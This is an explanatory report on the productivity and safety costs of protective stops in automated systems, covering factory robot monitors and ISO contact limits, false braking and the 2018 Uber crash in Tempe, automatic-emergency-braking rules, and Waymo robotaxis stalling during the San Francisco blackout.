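The harm from a false stop depends mainly on whether the robot can resume. For example, a policy might complete 95% of its tasks, each lasting 520 steps, or 26 seconds at 20 steps a second. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a false stop, and every false stop ends the task, success falls to about 56%. If the robot instead backs up and resumes, losing 1.4 seconds each time (the average for a false alarm in WAtcher's simulated tests), tasks take about 0.7 seconds longer on average, or 3%.

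The robot can resume with this little loss only if backing up is safe and the scene stays the same. A robot that backs up while pouring may spill the liquid, and a part on a conveyor keeps moving during the retreat. Retreats can also cause accidents. In WAtcher's 400-attempt test, 2 of the 39 remaining hazardous attempts went wrong during a retreat or protective stop.

### What WAtcher cost in ordinary tasks

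The most precise comparison of success rates covers 50 simulated tasks. With the monitor on, the success rate was 91.0% in standard scenes and 89.8% in randomized ones, compared with 90.8% and 89.7% with it off. Each figure comes from at least 5,000 attempts, so the monitor is unlikely to lower the overall success rate by more than about one percentage point.

Shan and colleagues also ran five ordinary tasks on a physical arm, such as stacking cups and placing rings on a peg. The arm succeeded in 151 of 200 attempts without the monitor and 148 of 200 with it. The 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. With the monitor, the arm retreated an average of 0.4 times per attempt, which probably added about half a second.

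Separate tests included staged hazards, such as a bottle in the arm's path. The monitor reduced accidents from 43 to 6 in 60 attempts and raised completed tasks from 18 to 44. Retreats added an average of 2.6 seconds to these attempts. With the hazards removed, the monitor raised a false alarm in 3 of 60 attempts.

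## Slowing and stopping for people on a motor production line

Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, put a two-armed robot on an electric-motor line at its factory in Pohang. The robot had no fence around it, and a monitor slowed or stopped the arms when people came near. These interruptions are routine because a worker has to approach every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and remove finished motors.

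### The soldering station

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a station with two robot arms, one with a gripper and the other with a soldering iron. The robot picks up a motor, places it in a holder, pushes three cables into holes in the motor's circuit board and solders them. People still did this job by hand after machines had taken over the rest of the line, because the cables bend and the clearance between cable and hole is 0.3 to 0.6 mm.

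The robot follows fixed movements where it can and uses small neural networks to grip the motor, insert the cables and position the iron. When a force sensor under the motor detects that a cable has caught on the board, the robot pulls back a few millimetres and tries again.

In 5 hours and 10 minutes, the robot produced 108 motors. It completed 322 of 324 insertion-and-soldering operations, or 99.4%. The two failures were on different motors, so about 98% of motors needed no repair. Both failures happened because the software registered a cable as fully inserted too early, not because of the safety monitor.

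The robot took an average of 159 seconds per motor, 13% longer than the 141 seconds experienced workers took. The 159 seconds exclude all safety pauses and slowdowns, so they don't account for this gap. Dividing the operating time by the number of motors produced gives 172 seconds per motor. The extra 13 seconds, or 8%, roughly measure the time lost when people approached, though they may include other short waits.

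If loading visits caused the whole loss, each visit reduced production by about a minute's output. A station that needed visits twice as often would then lose about twice as much.

### How the monitor works

A laser scanner at the corner of the station measures the surroundings in three dimensions. Software divides the space into 5 cm cubes and marks which contain the robot, its tools or something else. A neural network predicts ten times a second which cubes contain an obstacle, including those the scanner can't see clearly.

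The stop zone covers the space where the arms work, and the slow-down zone extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table. If obstacles fill more than 0.1% of the stop zone, the arms stop. If obstacles exceed that threshold only in the slow-down zone, the arms slow to 70% of normal speed. The robot resumes by itself once the zones are clear.

The stop zone contains about 8,900 cubes, so about nine must be occupied before the arms stop. This keeps a stray reading from halting production, which matters because the monitor makes about 1,600 checks per motor. But a fingertip at the edge of the zone might also fail to stop the arms.

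The network learned mostly in simulation, with moving boxes in place of people. At first it detected obstacles where there were none, partly because the simulation left out the robot's cables and tubing. Kim and colleagues corrected this by training it on less than eight minutes of recordings from the real station with nobody nearby. These recordings gave the network examples of when not to stop, but it was never trained on data from a real person. The study doesn't report how often the monitor failed to detect a person or stopped unnecessarily.

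### Three safety rules compared

To estimate the lost time, Kim and colleagues recorded the scanner data and the robot's movements while it made ten motors with workers present. They then replayed the recordings under different safety rules and added up the delays. The last column applies each increase to the 159-second cycle.

| Safety rule | Increase in production time | Time per motor |
|---|---|---|
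| Learned monitor with fixed stop and slow-down zones | 9% | 173 s |
| Stop zones that grow with the arms' speed | 11% | 176 s |
| Immediate stop for anything within 0.2 m of the table | 23% | 196 s |

The baseline robot never slows down, even with a hand in its path, so the measured loss includes some necessary stops. The strict safety tax, which counts only losses when no hazard is present, is therefore less than 9%. The 8% loss over the full production run suggests that the estimate for the learned monitor is about right.

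The ranking of the rules is less certain. Ten motors take about 27 minutes, long enough for roughly two loading visits. The difference between 9% and 11% is 32 seconds over the whole recording, and one or two stops could account for that. A replay also can't show how workers would change their habits under a stricter rule.

Unlike the learned monitor, the fixed-distance rule reacts to a single laser reading, and it stops the arms where the learned monitor might only slow them. The 14-point difference therefore reflects both the learned monitor's better perception and its milder response, and the replay doesn't separate their effects.

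All the researchers work for Neuromeka, and they chose the settings for every rule. They describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system. Certification might require wider margins or earlier stops, which would raise the 9%.

### How far away a person must be

The zones that grow with speed are a form of speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must come to rest before a person can reach it. The protective distance S is the smallest separation at which it can still do so:

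S = v_r t_r + b + v_h(t_r + t_s) + C + Z

The table uses Neuromeka's settings and assumes an arm moving at 0.5 m/s.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_r t_r | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 0.5 m/s × 0.1 s | 50 mm |
| b | How far the arm moves while braking | fixed | 5 mm |
| v_h(t_r + t_s) | How far the person moves while the system reacts and the arm stops | 2 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.01 s) | 220 mm |
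| C | How far a body part can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it | fixed | 210 mm |
| Z | Uncertainty about the positions of the robot and the person | 1 mm + 50 mm | 51 mm |
| S | Protective distance | sum | 536 mm |

With these settings, only 50 mm of the total depends on the arm's speed, so slowing down does little to shrink the zone. Even a barely moving arm needs 486 mm. This may be why the growing zones gave no advantage at such a small station, where half a metre around each part of the arm can extend well past the table.

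Delay has a much larger effect, since each extra 100 ms of reaction time adds 250 mm, of which 200 mm is the person's movement. Neuromeka's 0.1 seconds may be too short, because a monitor that updates ten times a second can take that long just to start processing a new reading. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods ...*, Bricher and Müller (2025) measured the longest delays when an event came just after the camera had taken an image, because the system then had to run most of its steps twice.

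The assumed stopping time also looks optimistic. Stopping from 0.5 m/s in 0.01 seconds requires a deceleration of about five times gravity. For a comparable arm, the UR10e, the survey *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) uses a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 50 mm. With those values and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the protective distance almost doubles, to 1.01 m. More of the workers' movements would then stop the robot, and the 11% would rise.

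The fixed stop zone that Neuromeka used in production doesn't always maintain this distance. Someone standing just outside the zone can be within half a metre of a moving arm, which slows down but doesn't stop, so the slowed arm must be unable to injure anyone it touches.

### How hard a robot may hit someone

This second approach, called power and force limiting, allows contact but caps its severity, with separate limits for different parts of the body. Force limits matter most for broad surfaces, such as the side of an arm, and pressure limits for edges and points. The limits also depend on whether the person can recoil or is trapped against something.

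Kim and colleagues used energy limits from Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. A moving arm's energy is

E = ½mv²

where m is the mass that takes part in the collision and v is the speed. At 70% of normal speed, the more energetic of the two arms reached 0.295 joules (J). Since energy rises with the square of speed, the highest permissible speed for a limit L is 70% × √(L / 0.295 J).

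| Body part | Energy limit | Highest speed, as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | 43% |
| Hand | 0.49 J | 90% |
| Lower arm | 1.30 J | 100% |
| Upper arm | 1.50 J | 100% |
| Chest | 1.60 J | 100% |

This confirms the study's figure of about 43% for the face. The exact value is 42.7%, and at 43% the energy would be 0.111 J, just over the limit. A movement that takes 10 seconds at normal speed takes about 14 seconds at 70% and 23 seconds at 42.7%. The lower speed would apply only while someone was in the slow-down zone, and the study doesn't estimate how much it would add to the 9%.

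Neuromeka left the face out of its assessment because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, below a standing person's head. But a worker who bends over the table to load cables could lower their face to that height.

The calculation also assumes a blunt impact from which the person can recoil. At this station, an arm could trap a hand against the table or the motor holder. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments with sharp or edged objects in which serious skin injuries occurred at impact speeds 5 to 20 times lower when the body part was trapped. An energy limit does not prevent burns from a soldering iron. Protection against these injuries depends on the stop zone.

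### What the standards require

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including tools and workpieces. A separate 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, gave the details of speed and separation monitoring and of power and force limiting. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of that specification.

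The protective-distance formula is now a binding part of the standard. The contact limits, which cover 29 body regions, are unchanged, but companies that rely on these limits must now measure contact forces and pressures and specifically assess contact with the head and face. Kim and colleagues checked their robot against the 2016 specification by calculating energies, which wouldn't satisfy the measurement requirement.

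The standard also covers the safety system's reliability. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the default for a protective stop is performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Designers can choose another level if a more thorough risk assessment supports it. A run of about five hours without an accident is too short to show reliability on that scale.

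In September 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave both parts legal effect in the European Union. Machinery built to them is presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover under the current directive. A new regulation replaces that directive on January 20, 2027.

### Independent measurements

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) reports the measured effect of resizing protective zones in two working robot cells. The researchers, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation in Germany, used a camera to record where people walked over several shifts. Their software counted how often each possible zone would have stopped the robot and recommended the one that would have lost the least time.

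The best zone size depends on how many people walk past. A robot needs a larger zone to move faster, because its braking distance grows with the square of its speed. But people who are only passing by enter a larger zone more often, which causes more stops.

In one cell, the recommended distance was 1.44 m instead of 1.74 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. The original zones had therefore kept output at least 8% below what the cells could achieve, and the full loss was larger because the new zones still stopped the robots. Unlike Neuromeka's figures, these come from changes in actual production. But Bajrami and colleagues were testing their own method, and they don't report how much productivity normally varied.

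Bricher and Müller compared safety systems in a task closer to Neuromeka's, in which a robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked beside it. Their best system used a camera to locate individual body parts and slowed the arm only when one came too close. The job took more than 15% less time with this system than with a laser scanner using conventional zones, and up to 35% less than with an arm that always moved slowly enough for safe contact. Compared with the camera system, the scanner therefore made the job at least 18% longer, and constant slow movement made it up to 54% longer.

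In Neuromeka's replay, the fixed-distance rule took 13% longer than the learned monitor, so the two comparisons roughly agree. The screw-tightening test involved only one person and one task, with ten repetitions per method, and the camera system isn't certified either.

### What the limits do to dexterous work

Neuromeka's robot kept inserting cables accurately during a shift with repeated slowdowns and stops. Slowing down adds time only to the robot's movements, not to steps such as melting solder.

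Heavier arms and tools must slow down more. The highest speed allowed is √(2E/m), where E is the energy limit and m is the colliding mass. If the mass is 4 kg, the arm may touch a hand at up to 0.49 m/s and a face at up to 0.23 m/s. If it is 16 kg, both speeds halve. Thumm and colleagues criticize a rule in the final draft of the 2025 standard that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. At that speed, a mass of 16 kg carries 0.5 J, slightly more than the limit for a hand.

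Fine work often needs pointed tools, which concentrate force on a small area. A force of 20 newtons (N) over 1 cm² produces a pressure of 20 N/cm², but on a tip of 1 mm² it produces 2,000 N/cm². Designers can pad an arm or round its edges, but they can't blunt a soldering iron or a cable end without affecting the job, so they have to slow the tool down or keep people away from it.

Force limits can also prevent a robot from finishing its task. When Bricher and Müller measured collision forces, they set their robot to stop if an outside force produced more than 20 newton-metres of torque at any joint. A push of 40 N half a metre from a joint reaches that limit. Threading a thin cable through a hole takes much less force, but a connector that needs 60 N to snap into place would stop the arm every time. Raising the limit would let the robot finish the job but also let the arm press harder on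 a trapped hand.

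## False alarms in automatic braking

When a robot on a production line stops needlessly, the factory loses a few seconds of output, but a car that brakes hard for nothing can injure its occupants or be hit from behind. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the software delay braking until a hazard is more certain, but the delay may leave too little room to stop when the hazard is real. In March 2018, an Uber test car with this kind of built-in delay killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

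### Why a car has to brake before it is sure

A car at speed v braking at a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. To avoid hitting a stationary object, it has to start braking at least v/2a seconds before it would otherwise reach the object. The table compares hard braking at 7 m/s², the most that Uber's software could apply, with an ordinary firm stop at 3 m/s².

| Speed | Latest start, hard braking | Latest start, ordinary braking |
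|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 0.8 s before, 9 m away | 1.9 s before, 21 m away |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | 1.4 s before, 29 m away | 3.4 s before, 67 m away |
| 62 mph (100 km/h) | 2.0 s before, 55 m away | 4.6 s before, 128 m away |

Real cars need to start earlier, because the software takes time to recognize the hazard and the brakes take time to reach full force.

Suppose a person is walking at 1.4 m/s toward the path of a car doing 45 mph. At the last moment when ordinary braking would be enough, the person is still 4.7 m from the point of impact, more than a lane's width, and may stop and wait. By the time only hard braking will work, the person is 2 m away and the danger is much clearer. A car that braked for everyone at the earlier point would also brake for many people who did not intend to step in front of it.

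Waiting makes the remaining stops harsher, which is worse for the traffic behind. For example, a second car might be following at 45 mph, one second (20 m) back, with a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The two cars collide at a relative speed of about 23 mph if the front car also brakes at 7 m/s², but they don't collide if it brakes at 3 m/s².

### The crash in Tempe

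The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had equipped a Volvo SUV with its own driving software, radars, cameras and a laser scanner. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 p.m., the SUV was driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead, away from any crosswalk.

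| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately still and moving along the next lane |
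| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; software recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

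The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not determine that she had been moving steadily toward the SUV's lane. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The SUV slowed slightly before the alarm because of a right turn planned at the next intersection.

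### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but no alarm sounded when it began.

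If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second wait because false alarms could trigger extreme maneuvers. The concern was plausible. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The investigators don't say how many of those collisions followed needless braking.

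The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the wait's effect. When the software recognized the emergency, the SUV was about 22 m from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance required decelerating at about 8.4 m/s², which was beyond the software's limit, though in police tests the SUV could average about 9 m/s² on that road. If the software had started braking at once within its own limits, the SUV would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph, compared with 39 mph in the crash, because the jerk limit would have kept the brakes from reaching full force in time. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

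The one-second wait removed the last chance to soften the collision, but there had been earlier, easier chances to prevent it. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 50 m away, and steady braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it before it reached her.

### The backups that didn't work

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver doesn't respond. Uber's system switched AEB off whenever the software was driving. The Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the Volvo's brake module had no way to rank competing commands.

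After the crash, Volvo simulated its AEB in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized the emergency. The SUV avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the benefit. But in a closed-course reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, a standard XC90 also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

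With both kinds of emergency braking unavailable, safety depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down toward the center console for 34% of the time the SUV was moving, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

Uber had also weakened this backup. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more test cars. Cameras recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The investigators also cite research showing that people monitor automation poorly and become less watchful as it becomes more reliable. Suppressing false alarms therefore shifted responsibility to a person whose attention was likely to drift.

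### What the Board blamed and what Uber changed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator looking at the phone instead of the road. It said that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to a weak safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

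The statement of probable cause does not include the braking design. The Board found separately that refusing to brake when a crash was unavoidable, and disabling Volvo's system without fully replacing it, increased the risk of testing on public roads. It accepted that a brief wait before braking might be technically reasonable in an unfinished system that produces false alarms, but objected to Uber combining the wait with other decisions that removed layers of protection.

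Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 without the wait before braking. The software now braked even when it could only make a crash less severe, and Volvo's automatic emergency braking stayed on. Uber had changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for competing brake commands. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

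Uber reported that removing the wait caused no increase in false alarms. But its cars were now limited to 25 mph during tests, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car. At that speed, a car can watch a possible hazard until 0.8 seconds before impact and still stop, so the result doesn't show that the same software would have avoided false alarms at 45 mph. Much of the burden of safety had shifted from occasional needless stops to slower driving and a smaller test area. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

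### Test drivers hurt by sudden stops

Needless braking still injures people in more advanced vehicles. The news site TechCrunch examined US Occupational Safety and Health Administration injury records for test drivers at Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that the test drivers had at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including sprains and whiplash.

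Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained stop, and at least two other injuries followed hard braking for no clear reason. Zoox drivers also described repeated stops. Some were for debris that wasn't there, while others happened because an internal fault shut down the driving system, which better obstacle recognition wouldn't prevent.

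Necessary stops may have caused some of the injuries. SlashGear describes a Waymo test driver who missed 175 days of work after the car braked hard for children in its path. This may be the same injury that BGR calls unexplained. If so, the two articles conflict on whether there was a hazard. A necessary stop isn't part of the safety tax even if it injures someone, though earlier and gentler braking might have prevented the injury.

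Waymo replied that safety was its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it had driven with human operators. Zoox replied that it took injuries seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the number was minimal compared with the millions of miles its fleet had driven. The injury count alone can't show whether the cars are improving, because it also depends on how far they drive. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose significantly as the companies expanded and drove more test miles. Zoox's drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

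Unexpected braking can also hurt people outside the car. In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 500 Zoox vehicles. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) records that unexpected sudden braking led to two rear-end crashes, both involving modified Toyota Highlanders. The injured people were motorcyclists, and Claims Journal (2024) describes their injuries as minor. Zoox recalled its software in 2025 and says it fixed the defect.

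### How the US standard tests for needless braking

Almost all new cars in the United States already have AEB, but no performance requirement is in force yet. NHTSA adopted one, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, in May 2024 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). In its tests, a car must avoid all contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must avoid pedestrians in daylight and darkness. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) adds that AEB must engage at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

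The standard checks for false activation in two scenarios. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used at roadworks, which can look like an obstacle on radar. In the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles. The car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration, about 2.5 m/s², to any braking by the driver, so a car may brake lightly and needlessly and still pass. These tests can catch two known weaknesses, but they can't measure how often a car brakes without cause in ordinary traffic, and a system that did so once in a thousand trips would probably pass both.

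The high-speed requirement makes false alarms harder to avoid, because at high speed AEB has to brake while the driver can still steer around the obstacle. Moving 2 m sideways in a hard swerve, at 5 m/s², takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. At 25 mph, AEB can wait until it is too late to swerve and still stop the car by braking hard. At 62 mph, it has to start braking about 2 seconds before impact, when an attentive driver may be about to change lanes.

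In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, asked a federal court to review the standard. Its president had said that the standard would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety. The court paused the case in February while the new administration reviewed the standard.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency finalizes that change. NHTSA explains in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that preliminary tests of 2025 models found difficulties at high speed and in low light. It also asks for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking, so the regulator, too,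 has yet to settle how often consumer cars brake needlessly. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous, as Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

### Weighing needless stops against prevented crashes

NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the AEB standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. If these projections are right and no carmaker complies early, a two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths and 48,000 more injuries.

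Needless braking would have to cause more than 24,000 injuries a year to cancel the projected reduction in injuries. Spread over roughly 250 million cars and light trucks, that is about one injury a year for every 10,000 vehicles. Few drivers would ever be injured this way, so neither personal experience nor a small test fleet could show whether the actual rate was higher or lower. The comparison also treats all injuries as equal, although a sprain from a sudden stop is usually less serious than being hit by a car.

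The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, compared actual crashes involving robotaxis and human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Robotaxi companies report even trivial contacts, while people often don't, so the researchers counted only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police. About 22% of 736 crashes with the automation engaged met that test, including 89 involving Waymo vehicles. Waymo's lower crash rate reflects its whole driving system, so it doesn't show how much automatic braking contributed. Counting crashes also misses people hurt by a sudden stop without a collision, as many of the injured test drivers were.

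## Stopping when unsure: robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

A self-driving car that is unsure what to do can stop and request advice from a person, which usually takes little time. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many of Waymo's driverless taxis to request advice within the same few hours. Some of them blocked intersections, buses and emergency vehicles while they waited.

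### What happened on December 20

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may request a "confirmation check" first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests spiked, staff fell behind, and the delays added to the existing congestion.

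Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. The cars had few problems in the first hours of the blackout. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and answers slowed. A car that has sent a request waits until a person responds, so some stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking cars or calling them back.

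Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that, by the regulator's definition, lasted at least two minutes and left the car unable to proceed without outside help. That is an average of about two stops per car, though some news reports mistook the total for the number of stalled cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

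These stops also include cars held up by traffic or by other drivers. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no long wait. The cars could therefore handle most dark intersections, and the problems occurred at the minority of crossings where they waited for a person.

It isn't clear how many of the waits were false interventions. Waymo notes in its filing that only an expert review of each stop could show for certain whether the car needed the help it received. Figures for ordinary days are also missing. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff assist their cars, and all seven refused to answer.

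### What it did to the city

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency considers this an undercount because staff were busy with the emergency. It also acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

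One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Waymo has a hotline for first responders that was supposed to get stalled cars cleared. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes.

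The surge in requests doesn't explain every incident. At about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge, firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. Reports of blocked streets peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, probably because cars already on the road still had to cross dark intersections to reach a depot or parking space.

### How a short check becomes a long wait

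Waymo (2026) reported in *Advice, not control* that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. This works as long as cars run into difficulties at different times, because an agent who has finished with one car can help the next. In a blackout, hundreds of cars run into the same difficulty at once.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 400 cars are driving in a blackout and each reaches a dark signal after every 20 minutes of driving. Ten agents each take one minute to answer a request, so the team can answer ten requests a minute. The table shows how quickly the waits can grow as the cars request confirmation at a larger share of crossings.

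| Share of crossings where a car asks | Requests per minute if no car is waiting | Average wait, including the answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 1 minute | 5 |
| 60% | 12 | 7 minutes | 67 |
| 75% | 15 | 13 minutes | 133 |

In the first row, agents are free half the time and almost every car gets an immediate answer. In the last row, the cars send three times as many requests but wait 13 times as long. The queue stops growing only because a waiting car sends no new requests. With N cars and a team that answers C requests a minute, each car gets one answer every N/C minutes. If it drives for D minutes between requests, the average wait once the queue has settled is

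W = N/C − D

In the last row, N/C is 40 minutes and D is 20/0.75, or about 27 minutes, which leaves 13 minutes of waiting. The formula applies only when requests exceed the team's capacity.

Increasing the team from 10 agents to 15 would clear the queue in the last row. So would taking about 125 of the 400 cars off the road, if they could leave without asking for more help. Changing the software so that cars ask for help at only 25% of crossings would also clear it, without extra staff.

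The example leaves out congestion, which makes waits longer. A jammed intersection is harder for an agent to assess, and a car that has permission to go may be stuck behind one that doesn't. If each request took 90 seconds instead of 60, the average wait in the last row would rise from 13 minutes to 33.

Transmission delay hardly matters here because the cars wait for minutes. According to Markey's office, Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 ms to its agents in the United States and 250 ms to those overseas. At the March hearing described below, a city supervisor objected to Waymo's reliance on agents in the Philippines, but the overseas connection adds only about a tenth of a second each way.

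### Operational failure or design failure

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" in an interview reported by Fortune. In his view, the company couldn't support so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble. He thought the cars' software had not failed. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that he also called the failure "entirely foreseeable".

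The timeline partly supports him. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend service after the surge began, and the ambulance got stuck during that hour. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's managers said they had waited because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

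In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested several possible causes but stressed that he was speculating. The outage might have cut the wireless link between cars and staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that cellular networks failed, though Waymo's filing doesn't mention this as a cause. The cars might have rejected the advice they received, since their software can overrule a remote agent. The company might also have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

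Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A system that treats each car separately may answer requests in the order they arrive, even though a car at the back of a line can't use its answer until the car in front moves. If one car is blocking four others, answering it first lets all five move.

Smith also criticizes the fallback itself. A self-driving car that can't continue its trip should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", and Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in level 3 of the industry's classification, where the car may still need a person to take over, rather than level 4, where it can reach safety on its own.

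Companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road, if they can't communicate with an agent in time. During the blackout, some of Waymo's cars stayed at the intersection instead, so the failure was partly one of design as well as operations. More staff or an earlier suspension would have shortened the queue, but so would software that requested confirmation less often or moved the car out of the way after a minute without an answer. Waymo says it created the confirmation rule out of caution during its early deployment and had to refine it to suit a larger fleet.

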